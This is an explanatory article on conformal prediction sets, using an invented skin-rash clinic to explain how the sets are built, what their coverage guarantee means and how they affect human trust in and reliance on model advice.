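# Conformal prediction sets as a way to communicate model uncertainty to human decision-makers

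## What a set of possible answers tells a person that one answer does not

A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers to a question. A statistical procedure builds the list so that, over many questions, such lists contain the correct answer at a rate the designer chose in advance, say nine times in ten. Machine-learning researchers developed the procedure in the 1990s to attach a dependable statement of uncertainty to a model's output. Since about 2022, some researchers have also studied these sets as advice for human decision-makers.

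A person who makes a decision with a model's advice learns the correct answer only afterwards, if at all. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis within days, but Bellotti and Zhao (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* that with patient survival or credit scoring, the outcome may stay unknown for several years. While deciding, the person can judge the advice only by their own knowledge of the case and whatever the advice indicates about its own reliability.

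### Two patients and four diagnoses

Take an invented clinic in which a doctor examines photographs of rashes with a model's help. To keep things small, every rash is eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer or ringworm. These four possible answers are the labels, and a model that assigns cases to labels is a classifier. The correct answer for a given patient, which nobody in the room knows yet, is the true label. Two patients send in photographs, and the model produces these numbers:

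| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Skin cancer | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Patient 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The scores look like probabilities, and in a neural network they usually come from the softmax function. The network's last layer gives each label i a raw number z_i. Softmax converts it to exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all labels j, so every score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores add up to 1. For patient 1, eczema scores fifteen times as high as psoriasis because its raw number is about 2.7 higher. The formula does not ensure that labels scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten.

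A score that does have that meaning is a calibrated probability. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition: a label is correct in a share b of the cases in which the model assigns it probability b. If the scores above are calibrated, 45 of every 100 patients with an eczema score of 0.45 have eczema. Neural networks are often miscalibrated and tend to be overconfident. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) therefore treats softmax scores as a heuristic that may be "arbitrarily overfit or otherwise untrustworthy". Engineers can recalibrate the scores on fresh data, but the strongest methods, which aim for calibration within every overlapping subgroup, need more data than is available for most tasks with many labels.

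### Four ways to show the same case

The doctor need not see the whole row of numbers. Most interfaces show something shorter, and four of the short forms matter here.

| Display | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer alone | eczema | eczema |
| Top answer with a confidence number | eczema, 90% | eczema, 45% |
| Top-k set, with k = 2 | eczema, psoriasis | eczema, psoriasis |
| Conformal set | eczema | eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer |

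The simplest point answer gives only the top label, which makes the two patients look identical. But if the scores are calibrated, "eczema" is wrong for more than half of patients like the second, and about one in five of them has skin cancer.

A confidence number lets the doctor tell the two patients apart. The format is familiar in medicine. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, a 2025 catalogue, recommends showing a model's confidence beside its prediction, and one clinician interviewed for it remarked that colleagues also say how sure they are when they give an opinion. But the number doesn't show how the other 55% is divided among the alternatives. Skin cancer could account for 40 of those 55 percentage points or for none of them, and the doctor would see the same screen. Any error in the model's calibration also affects the number.

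A top-k set contains the k labels that the model ranks highest, with k the same for every case. The doctor sees an alternative, but learns nothing about the patient from the length of the list because it is fixed in advance. No choice of k suits both patients, because k = 2 leaves skin cancer off patient 2's list and k = 3 includes it on patient 1's, where the model gave it a probability of 3%.

Conformal sets vary in length. A set includes every label whose score reaches a cut-off, which the designer computes from calibration data (labelled cases not used to train the model). If the cut-off is 0.20, patient 1 gets a singleton, a set with exactly one label, and patient 2 gets three labels. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. The error rate, written α, is the share of cases in which the designer allows the set to miss the true label, so an error rate of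 10% means a target coverage of 90%.

Sets that vary in length can also need fewer labels on average. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, built fixed-length and conformal sets from the same models and matched their coverage as closely as they could. On photographs of everyday objects, top-3 sets contained the true label in 95.0% of cases, and conformal sets contained it in 94.1% with an average of 1.68 labels. When the task was to name the emotion in an online comment, where the model was weaker, the conformal sets needed 2.49 labels on average.

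Real displays mix these forms, so it helps to check exactly what a study showed its participants. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the scores and the model's ranking of the labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared a conformal set against no advice, a top answer with its softmax score, and a top-10 list with a score for every label, which gives more information than a bare top-k set.

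The full row of scores contains everything in all four displays, so if the scores are calibrated and there are few labels, it is hard to see what the set adds. The case for the set is that its coverage does not depend on the scores being right, which they may not be, and that nobody reads a row of a thousand numbers.

### What the reader of a set learns, and what stays hidden

The doctor learns from patient 2's set that eczema, psoriasis and skin cancer all remain possible. Hullman and colleagues, who use a similar example of a doctor diagnosing skin conditions remotely, suggest that without such a list, the possibilities a hurried doctor considers may depend on which cases came in recently.

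The doctor also learns that the model's scores count against ringworm, which the set leaves out. This helps only a little when there are four labels, but in a task with a thousand, most of the information in a short list comes from the labels it excludes. An excluded label may still be correct. At an error rate of 10%, about one set in ten leaves out the true label, and the doctor can't tell from the screen which sets those are.

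The length of the list also shows how far the model could narrow the choice. Zhang and colleagues built sets with a 95% coverage target for 25,000 photographs, using a model that sorts images into a thousand classes. The set had one label or none for 13,967 photographs and more than 60 labels for 1,179. Shorter sets were not more likely to contain the true label in these data. Coverage was 96.1% for sets with at most one label and 97.8% for those with 16 to 30. A set with one label is more useful to the person because it leaves nothing to choose.

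Length has an odd case at the bottom of the scale. Some versions of the method can return an empty set, and an empty set does not mean extreme confidence. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, note that a set containing every label is certain to be correct but useless, while an empty one is certain to be wrong. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, show how one arises. Their program compared a handwritten 6 with each of the ten digits and found that it fitted none of them well. The best fit was 4, with a score of 1.43% on a scale where a label needs more than 5% to enter the 95% set. An empty set is a warning that the case is unlike the ones the model has learned from. (In the clinic it cannot occur, since the highest of four scores that add up to 1 is at least 0.25.)

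A set doesn't show how likely each of its labels is. A third patient might have scores of 0.22 for eczema, 0.21 for psoriasis, 0.56 for skin cancer and 0.01 for ringworm. The cut-off of 0.20 gives this patient the same three labels as patient 2, although skin cancer now has the highest score. Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability translates directly into a decision, while a person given a set must still find a way to choose among its labels.

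Gammerman and Vovk describe a partial remedy, which is to show several sets for one case, for instance at 80%, 95% and 99%. The sets are nested, so a label in the 80% set has more support than one that enters only at 99%. For patient 2, lowering the target coverage would raise the cut-off and remove skin cancer first and then psoriasis, so the doctor could recover the model's ranking. Showing several sets also makes the screen busier.

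### Calibrated trust

The extra information in a prediction set is useful only if it changes when the person follows the model. A person has calibrated trust if they rely on another party's input more when it is likely to be right and less when it is likely to be wrong. The term comes from research on industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to rely on a machine. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where it does not merit it, from disuse, which is rejecting capabilities that it does have. They argue that trust matters because it guides reliance when fully understanding the machine is impractical. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) adds the condition that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A doctor who follows the model because the interface looks professional does not meet this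 condition, even if the model is good.

The two failures are now called over-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which it defines as rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude, so a display that raises trust may not improve reliance. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) gave 15 people a top answer and another 15 a conformal set for the same 18 images. Reported trust in the model averaged 5.87 out of 10 in the first group and 8.00 in the second, while accuracy was 0.76 in both. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a difference in accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the extra trust was better placed.

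How often people agree with the model is no better a measure, because someone who always agrees scores 100%. Agreement has to be counted separately for correct and incorrect advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for visual puzzles on which the model was right six times in ten. People who saw the model's answer with a probability for every option agreed with 75.8% of its correct answers, and found the right solution themselves in 37.5% of the cases where it was wrong. People who saw a written explanation instead agreed with more of the correct answers (84.2%) but found the right solution less often when the model was wrong (16.2%), though with 20 people per group neither difference was statistically significant. By contrast, teams in the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) were more likely to miss correct help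 than to be misled. They missed 3.9% of their chances to take correct help, and the model misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right.

A doctor over-relies on a set by giving up a correct diagnosis because it is not in the set, and under-relies by insisting on a diagnosis outside the set when the true one is in it. The set's length is meant to help the doctor avoid both errors, by accepting "eczema" for patient 1 and examining patient 2 more closely. If this works, doctor and model together may do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Experiments are needed to establish whether people benefit in this way.

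The trust discussed so far is the person's trust in the model. If the person also states a set, the system can adjust how much it relies on the person. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, study systems in which the person first lists the answers that seem plausible, and the model returns a refined version of that list. The person's list is called the human set, written H(x) for a case x. Suppose the doctor writes "psoriasis, skin cancer" for patient 2. Like the model's set, this list shows what the doctor still considers, what the doctor has dismissed, and how unsure the doctor is. The model's trust in the doctor is a rule for how much weight a label gains from appearing in H(x), and the rule is well calibrated if the weight matches how often this doctor's lists contain the true label. Noorani and colleagues argue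 that exchanging sets lets each party calibrate its trust in the other. They offer this as a reason for the design, but the results they report concern error rates and the accuracy of people's final answers, which are not direct measures of trust.

### From hedged predictions to human users

Conformal prediction grew out of the theory of random sequences, which Vladimir Vovk had studied in Moscow under the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Vovk developed the method between 1996 and 1999 with Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik. An early statement is *Learning by Transduction* by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (2013), a 1998 paper put online in 2013, which describes a classifier that returns a prediction with a measure of the evidence for it. The less computationally demanding "split" version, now the most widely used, followed in 2002. Glenn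 Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while he and Vovk were writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer that became the field's standard reference. For years afterwards, research concentrated on making sets valid and small. Babbar and colleagues noted in 2022 that the earlier work they reviewed had neither involved experts nor asked whether the sets were useful to them. A group around Eleni Straitouri began studying the same question that year with simulated experts, and larger trials with human participants followed in 2024. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites two established lines of such work, one in which the set narrows an expert's options and another in which the model prunes and extends a set that the person has proposed.

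## Building a prediction set and choosing its error rate

So far we have assumed a cut-off of 0.20 in the clinic example. Designers usually compute the cut-off with split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model and takes a few lines of code. Most of the effort goes into the calibration data, because somebody has to establish the true label of every case.

### The procedure

The designer first chooses an error rate α and a nonconformity score. The score is a number s(x, y) that measures how badly label y fits case x according to the model. The simplest one is 1 minus the label's probability, so a label with probability 0.90 scores 0.10 and a label with probability 0.04 scores 0.96. Four steps remain:

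1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Compute the score of the true label in each of these cases.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, compute the score of every possible label, and put into the set each label that scores at or below the cut-off.

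Suppose the clinic has 19 old photographs of rashes for which later tests settled the diagnosis. With α = 0.10, k is 20 × 0.90 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.80, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.20, because a label's score is 1 minus its probability. This is the same cut-off as in the clinic example, so patient 1 again gets {eczema} and patient 2 gets {eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer}.

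The calibration cases have to be new to the model because a model usually fits its training cases better than it fits new ones. Scores from the training cases would be too low, and so would the cut-off. Full conformal prediction, an older and more general method described in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), avoids holding data out. It adds the new case to the training data with one candidate label, retrains the model, and checks whether the new case's score is unusually high compared with the others. It then repeats these steps for each remaining label. This uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, but the clinic would have to train four models for each patient.

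### Why nine sets in ten contain the true label

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Patients who arrive independently from one population satisfy this assumption. Under it, the new patient differs from the 19 old ones only in that nobody knows the new patient's diagnosis yet.

Suppose we knew the new patient's true diagnosis. We could then add the score of that label to the 19 calibration scores, making 20, and assume that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so each rank has a probability of 1/20. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score ranks from 1 to 18 among the 20, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In practice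 we don't need to know the diagnosis, because step 4 compares every label with the cut-off and the true label is one of them.

For any n, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, it is at least that number and exceeds it by less than 1. Dividing by n + 1 gives both bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) < 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

At α = 0.10, the upper bound is 95% with 19 calibration cases and 90.1% with 999. The lower bound still holds when some scores are equal, but the upper bound does not. To account for ties, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates add to the upper bound the probability that the new score equals a calibration score. Bellotti and Zhao note that adding a little random noise to the scores removes the ties.

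The "+ 1" in the formula for k matters when n is small. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.10, the formula selects the tenth smallest score, which by the rank argument covers a new case with a probability of 10/11, or 91%. The ninth smallest score covers 90% of the calibration cases, but it would cover a new case with a probability of only 9/11, or 82%. With fewer than nine cases at the same α, k is larger than n and there is no score to select. By convention, the cut-off is then infinite, so every set contains every label. The smallest n that avoids this is (1 − α)/α, rounded up, which is 9 for an error rate of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

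The coverage guarantee does not depend on how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and each set is a random selection of labels just large enough to reach the target coverage. A good model produces smaller sets with the same guarantee.

The argument requires the designer to fix the score before looking at the calibration data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the example of a designer who has two trained models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration data. The guarantee then no longer holds, even if the cases are exchangeable. It would also fail if the designer chose the wording of a prompt this way.

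The proof establishes marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases. This average can hide lower coverage in some groups of patients, and the guarantee fails if new patients differ from the old ones.

### Choosing the error rate

Suppose the six largest of the clinic's 19 scores are 0.50, 0.58, 0.71, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.95. The same calibration data then give a different cut-off for each error rate.

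| Error rate α | Cut-off score | Lowest probability admitted | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14th: 0.50 | 0.50 | eczema | (empty) |
| 0.20 | 16th: 0.71 | 0.29 | eczema | eczema, psoriasis |
| 0.10 | 18th: 0.80 | 0.20 | eczema | eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer |
| 0.05 | 19th: 0.95 | 0.05 | eczema, psoriasis | eczema, psoriasis, skin cancer |
| 0.01 | none | 0 | all four | all four |

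Lowering the error rate from 20% to 10% adds skin cancer to patient 2's list. Lowering it again to 5% adds psoriasis to patient 1's list, which had contained only one diagnosis, even though the model gives psoriasis a probability of only 6%. At 1%, the formula requires a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so the doctor gets the full list of diagnoses for every patient.

A label belongs to the set when its conformal p-value is greater than the error rate α, so each label drops out once α reaches its p-value. The p-value is the number of calibration scores at or above the label's own score, plus 1, divided by n + 1. For patient 2, skin cancer scores 0.79 and two calibration scores are at least that high, so its p-value is 3/20, or 0.15. The p-values for eczema, psoriasis and ringworm are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05. The percentages in Gammerman and Vovk's example of the handwritten 6 are also conformal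 p-values. These values are not probabilities that the labels are correct, and patient 2's four add up to only 0.75.

The designer has to judge how many misses are acceptable, weighing the harm of a set without the true label against the burden of a longer one. α counts every miss equally, so wrongly leaving out ringworm counts as much as wrongly leaving out skin cancer. When some mistakes are more harmful than others, Angelopoulos and Bates point to a family of related methods called risk control, which limit an average loss that the designer defines. Straitouri and colleagues instead search for the α at which the person using the sets answers most accurately. The standard guarantee holds for an α fixed in advance, so a designer who compares the sets produced by several values should do so on data other than the calibration cases.

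The model's accuracy can affect the size of the sets more than α does. To match the coverage of their top-3 sets, Cresswell and colleagues set α to the miss rate of those sets. This was 2.1% when people classified names in sentences and 8.5% when they named the emotion in a comment, with ten possible labels in each task. The sets for names were smaller despite the much stricter error rate, averaging 1.82 labels against 2.49 for comments. The model's top answer was right for 91.1% of the names and 67.2% of the comments.

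### Three ways to score a label

With 1 minus the probability as the score, a label's place in the set depends only on its own probability. In 2020, Romano and colleagues proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS), which use a different score. APS ranks the labels from most to least probable and scores each one by adding its probability to those of all the labels ranked above it. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, adding labels until the total passed 0.90 would be enough for 90% coverage. Since they are not, calibration finds the total needed for that coverage, which might be 0.93.

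Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) add a penalty for labels far down the ranking. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) adds λ × (rank − k_reg) to the APS score of every label ranked below position k_reg. The designer chooses both λ and k_reg. With λ = 0.10 and k_reg = 1, the penalty is 0.10 for the second label, 0.20 for the third and 0.30 for the fourth.

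| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Skin cancer | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, 1 − probability | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Patient 1, APS | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Patient 1, RAPS | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Patient 2, 1 − probability | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Patient 2, APS | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Patient 2, RAPS | 0.45 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

Each score needs its own calibration. Suppose this gives a cut-off of 0.97 for APS and 1.00 for RAPS. For patient 1, APS then returns eczema and psoriasis, whereas the simple score returned only one label. For patient 2, APS returns the same three labels as before. RAPS returns eczema alone for patient 1, and eczema and psoriasis for patient 2. The cut-offs are invented, but the differences typically go in this direction.

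According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple score gives the smallest sets on average, but it tends to miss the true label too often in hard groups of cases and too rarely in easy ones. APS was meant to correct this, but it produces larger sets, and fewer of them contain a single label. The sets become very large when there are many possible labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues used APS and RAPS to build 90% sets from the same model on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The APS sets held 19 labels on average, and the RAPS sets held 2.

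Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the difference to the bottom of the ranking, where hundreds of classes get tiny probabilities and their order is mostly chance. If the true label lies in this tail in 5% of the calibration cases, a 95% APS set has to extend deep into the tail to include it, which adds many irrelevant classes. RAPS adds a penalty to the scores of these low-ranked classes, so they are less likely to enter the set. They also prove that RAPS with well-chosen settings is at least as good as a list of fixed length.

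A list of 2 labels gives its reader very different advice from a list of 19. Cresswell and colleagues used RAPS to build the sets in their trials. With four diagnoses, there is no long tail of labels to suppress, but the penalty can still remove a label that matters, as it did with patient 2's skin cancer, because it depends on the label's rank, not its meaning. The designer should choose λ and k_reg using data other than the calibration cases, for the same reason as when choosing between two models.

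The length of an APS set also depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) tracks a 100-class image model during training. After accuracy had levelled off, further training made the probabilities more concentrated, and the average set grew from 17.3 labels to 58.6. The paper's theoretical analysis also finds this tension between short sets and concentrated probabilities for APS in particular. A long set may therefore reflect how engineers trained the model as well as how difficult the case is, and a doctor can't tell these causes apart. Comparing set lengths between two versions of a model is risky for the same reason.

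### Empty sets

At α = 0.30, patient 2's set was empty because the model spread its probability over three diseases and no diagnosis reached 0.50. This can happen even with an ordinary photograph.

Some empty sets are unavoidable when the model's accuracy exceeds the target coverage. For example, suppose a model's top answer is right in 95% of cases and the chosen error rate is 10%. If every set included the top answer, coverage would be at least 95%. But with many calibration cases and no ties, coverage is close to 90%. So in at least about 5% of cases, the top answer is right but the set leaves it out. These sets are empty because the top answer is always the first label to enter.

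APS can produce empty sets in the easiest cases. The usual version includes a random step that keeps coverage from overshooting the target. A label's score is the total probability of the labels ranked above it, plus its own probability multiplied by a random number u between 0 and 1. Patient 1's eczema then scores 0.90u. If the cut-off is 0.85, eczema is left out whenever u is above 0.944, so patient 1 gets an empty set about one time in eighteen. Patient 2's eczema scores 0.45u, which can never exceed 0.85, so patient 2 never gets an empty set, despite having the less clear diagnosis. RAPS uses the same random step.

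An empty set can therefore be either a warning about the case or an artifact of the procedure, depending on the score used. The designer has to know which it is before deciding what to display. A blank list is a poor choice because the doctor might mistake it for a software fault.

When randomized APS produces an empty set, it is sensible to add the top label. Angelopoulos and Bates's version always includes at least one label, because it adds labels until the running total of their probabilities reaches the cut-off. Adding a label to an empty set can't lower coverage, since an empty set always misses the true label, but it does raise coverage above the target.

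With the simple score, the same remedy would be misleading. At α = 0.30, patient 2 would get "eczema" alone, which would look exactly like patient 1's well-supported singleton. It would be more accurate to report that no diagnosis reached the required probability, then list the two or three best candidates, marked as such. Lowering the error rate to 20% would also help this patient, because the set is then no longer empty.

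A designer can build a separate warning for unusual cases. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system in which a second model scores how unusual each input is. The system deliberately returns an empty set for inputs that score above a threshold, and a set with at least one label for all others. By calibrating this threshold together with the one that determines which labels enter the set, the designer can limit false alarms to 5% of ordinary cases and keep 90% coverage among the cases that pass. An empty set then always means that the input was flagged as unusual, and the screen can display that warning in words.

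### Scores from a language model

A language model produces text, so the designer has to extract a score for each label. This is easy when the possible answers form a fixed list. The prompt presents the four diagnoses as options A to D, and the program reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, the unit of text it generates. Suppose the letters get 0.36, 0.24, 0.168 and 0.032, and the remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens. Dividing these four probabilities by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.45, 0.30, 0.21 and 0.04, the same scores as in patient 2's row. The rest of the procedure is the same as for any classifier.

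These numbers may change with details such as the order of the options, which can make the sets larger. Coverage still holds as long as the calibration cases and the new case use the same prompt and rules. The model also does not need training on the task. For their photographs, Cresswell and colleagues used CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, without training it further on those images.

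Some commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities. The designer can instead ask the same question 50 times and use the share of answers that name each label. Ties are then a problem because every label that never comes up has a score of 1. A cut-off below 1 excludes all of these labels, and a cut-off of 1 includes them all.

When there is no fixed list of options, the model can write one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) does this for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model proposes several next actions, the program presents them to the model as a multiple-choice question, and the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters serve as the scores. The robot carries out the action if the conformal set contains only one, and asks a person if it contains more.

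If a generated list of options contains the correct answer in only 85% of cases, no cut-off can raise coverage above 85%, because even a set with every option misses the rest. Calibration reveals this problem because a correct answer that is missing from the list counts as an infinite score. When clearly more than 10% of the calibration scores are infinite, the cut-off for α = 0.10 is infinite too. Generating more options raises the limit on coverage but tends to lengthen the lists. Ren and colleagues include an option for "not listed here", which formally restores coverage because it is the true label whenever the list lacks the correct answer, but a person whose set is correct only through this option still doesn't have the answer.

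When answers are open-ended, a model can split its probability between different names for the same thing. "Ringworm" and "tinea corporis" are the same infection, so if the model gives each a probability of 0.25, both score 0.75 when the disease should score 0.50. The set may then list the disease twice or leave it out, unless the program first groups answers with the same meaning. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so a detailed answer tends to score worse than a vague one.

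The hardest part is deciding what counts as correct. If the output is a treatment plan of several paragraphs, somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable before it can serve as a calibration case. If the designer uses another model for this, the coverage guarantee applies to plans that model classifies as acceptable, whether or not a doctor would agree. The method is much easier to justify when the designer can list all the possible answers beforehand.

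### How many calibration cases are enough

The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn, but the clinic draws only one. The cut-off computed from that sample fixes the sets' coverage among future patients, which may be above or below the target. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) emphasizes that the guarantee controls only the mean of this realized coverage, not how often a sample leads to coverage below the target.

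*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) shows that, for exchangeable cases without ties, realized coverage over an unlimited run of future cases follows a beta distribution with parameters ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This distribution does not depend on the model or the type of data. For 19 cases and α = 0.10, the parameters are 18 and 2. If a hundred clinics each calibrated on their own 19 cases, their average coverage would be about 90%, but about 42 of them would have coverage below 90%, about 20 below 85% and about 8 below 80%. About 25 would have coverage above 95% and would be showing their doctors longer lists than necessary.

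More cases narrow the spread, though slowly. Marques calculates how many the designer needs for realized coverage to fall within a given distance of a 90% target with a probability of 95%:

| Permitted distance from 90% | Calibration cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 128 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,448 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 13,821 |

Halving the permitted distance between actual coverage and the target takes about four times as many calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 sufficient for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives about a 96% chance that coverage will be between 88% and 92% with 1,000 cases and a target of 90%.

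A thousand labelled cases may be easy to collect for photographs of household objects, which almost anybody can label. For rashes, each case needs laboratory tests or a specialist's time. For loans, the main difficulty is delay, because a lender who waits several years for the outcomes calibrates on applicants who may no longer resemble the current ones. Cases held out for calibration cannot be used for training, so a clinic with only a few hundred labelled photographs has to choose between a better model and a more dependable cut-off. If the "true" labels in the calibration data are one dermatologist's opinions, the sets will contain that dermatologist's opinion nine times in ten, and that opinion will sometimes be wrong.

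## What the coverage guarantee promises and how to check it

If a designer sets α to 5%, the guarantee of 95% coverage is an average over new patients and over the calibration cases the clinic might have drawn. A clinic usually calibrates only once, so coverage among its own patients can still fall below 95%.

A stricter error rate (α) can make the coverage guarantee apply to one particular cut-off. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a formula for how much stricter it has to be. By that formula, with 1,000 calibration cases, an α of about 8.4% is enough for a 95% chance that coverage among future patients is at least 90%.

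### Why the percentage does not apply to a single set

The 95% coverage guarantee is an average over patients, so it doesn't imply that a particular set has a 95% chance of containing the diagnosis. Suppose a program ignores the photograph and lists all four possible diagnoses for a randomly chosen 95% of patients and none for the other 5%. Its coverage is exactly 95%, but each full list has a 100% chance of containing the diagnosis and each empty list has a 0% chance.

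Before the next patient arrives, the doctor can expect the prediction set to contain the true label with 95% probability. Once the doctor has seen the patient and the set, that probability may be higher or lower, and the guarantee does not specify it.

People make the same mistake with confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval for average blood pressure comes from a procedure that captures the true average in 95% of repeated samples, but many readers think a given interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Hullman and colleagues note that even researchers have trouble interpreting these intervals, and that some applied papers wrongly describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. Bellotti and Zhao explain a set {B, D} at the 95% level as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. In a later example in the same article, sets with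 a 90% target cover 94% of men and 85% of women, so 90% is the wrong figure for any patient whose sex the doctor knows.

### What an average hides

Suppose 80% of the clinic's patients are easy cases, with coverage of 98%, and 20% are hard cases, with coverage of 83%. Overall coverage is 0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 83% = 95%, as promised.

| Out of 1,000 patients | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
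| Sets that miss the true label | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Misses expected by a doctor who trusts every set equally | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A doctor who trusts every set equally will be right about the overall miss rate but wrong about the rate in each group. Suppose a follow-up test would reveal the diagnosis whenever the set misses it, and the test is worth doing if the chance of a miss is above 10%. The doctor assumes a 5% chance for every patient and orders no tests. But the chance is 17% for the 200 hard cases, and testing them would have caught 34 of the 50 misses. If the test were cheaper and worth doing above 3%, the same doctor would test all 1,000 patients, including 800 whose chance of a miss is only 2%.

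Being more suspicious of long lists would not necessarily help, since shorter sets were no more reliable in Zhang and colleagues' data.

The gaps can be much larger than in this example. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's predictions could have 95% coverage overall and 0% for patients under 25, if coverage for older patients were high enough to compensate.

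### Why no method can promise coverage for every patient

A patient would like conditional coverage, meaning that for every possible case x, the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α given that the case is x. Vovk proves that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The argument builds on earlier work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

We can see what this guarantee would require of a method by comparing two populations. They are identical, except that in the second, every patient whose photograph falls within a very narrow range has ringworm. If the range is narrow enough, the training and calibration data will almost certainly contain no photographs from it, so the data will look the same in both populations and the method will produce the same sets. In the second population, the guarantee requires the sets for that range to include ringworm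 with a probability of at least 1 − α. The method must therefore include ringworm just as often for that range in the first population, where those patients may not have it. The same argument applies to any other label.

The same reasoning applies to every label and almost every photograph. The average set must therefore contain at least (1 − α) times the number of labels, which at α = 5% is 3.8 of the clinic's four diagnoses, or 950 of a thousand labels. The reasoning does not apply when inputs repeat exactly. If the input were a form with three tick boxes, many patients would fill it in identically, and the designer could calibrate on those patients alone.

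Barber and colleagues studied a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients, without naming the subgroups in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to build 99.5% sets. This works because if more than 5% of the sets in such a subgroup missed the true outcome, that subgroup alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%. For numerical predictions, where the set is an interval, they proved that no method can provide this guarantee with substantially narrower intervals. Designers who want smaller sets have to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes, or name the groups they care about.

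### Coverage for named groups and labels

Once the groups are named, the designer can split the calibration data by group and compute a cut-off for each one, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument then holds within each group, so each has its own guarantee. Class-conditional calibration does the same for labels. For skin cancer, the designer computes a cut-off using only patients who had skin cancer, and a new patient's set includes skin cancer if its score is at or below that cut-off. At α = 10%, a patient with skin cancer then has at least a 90% chance of getting a set that includes it. For a dangerous disease, this may matter more than coverage averaged over all diagnoses.

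Both methods need much more data. If 1,000 calibration cases are divided among 20 equal groups, each cut-off is based on 50 cases, and a group's coverage typically deviates from a 90% target by about four percentage points, compared with about one for a cut-off based on all 1,000. A task with a thousand labels would need a million calibration cases to have 1,000 for each label. At α = 10%, a label with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite cut-off, so it appears in every set.

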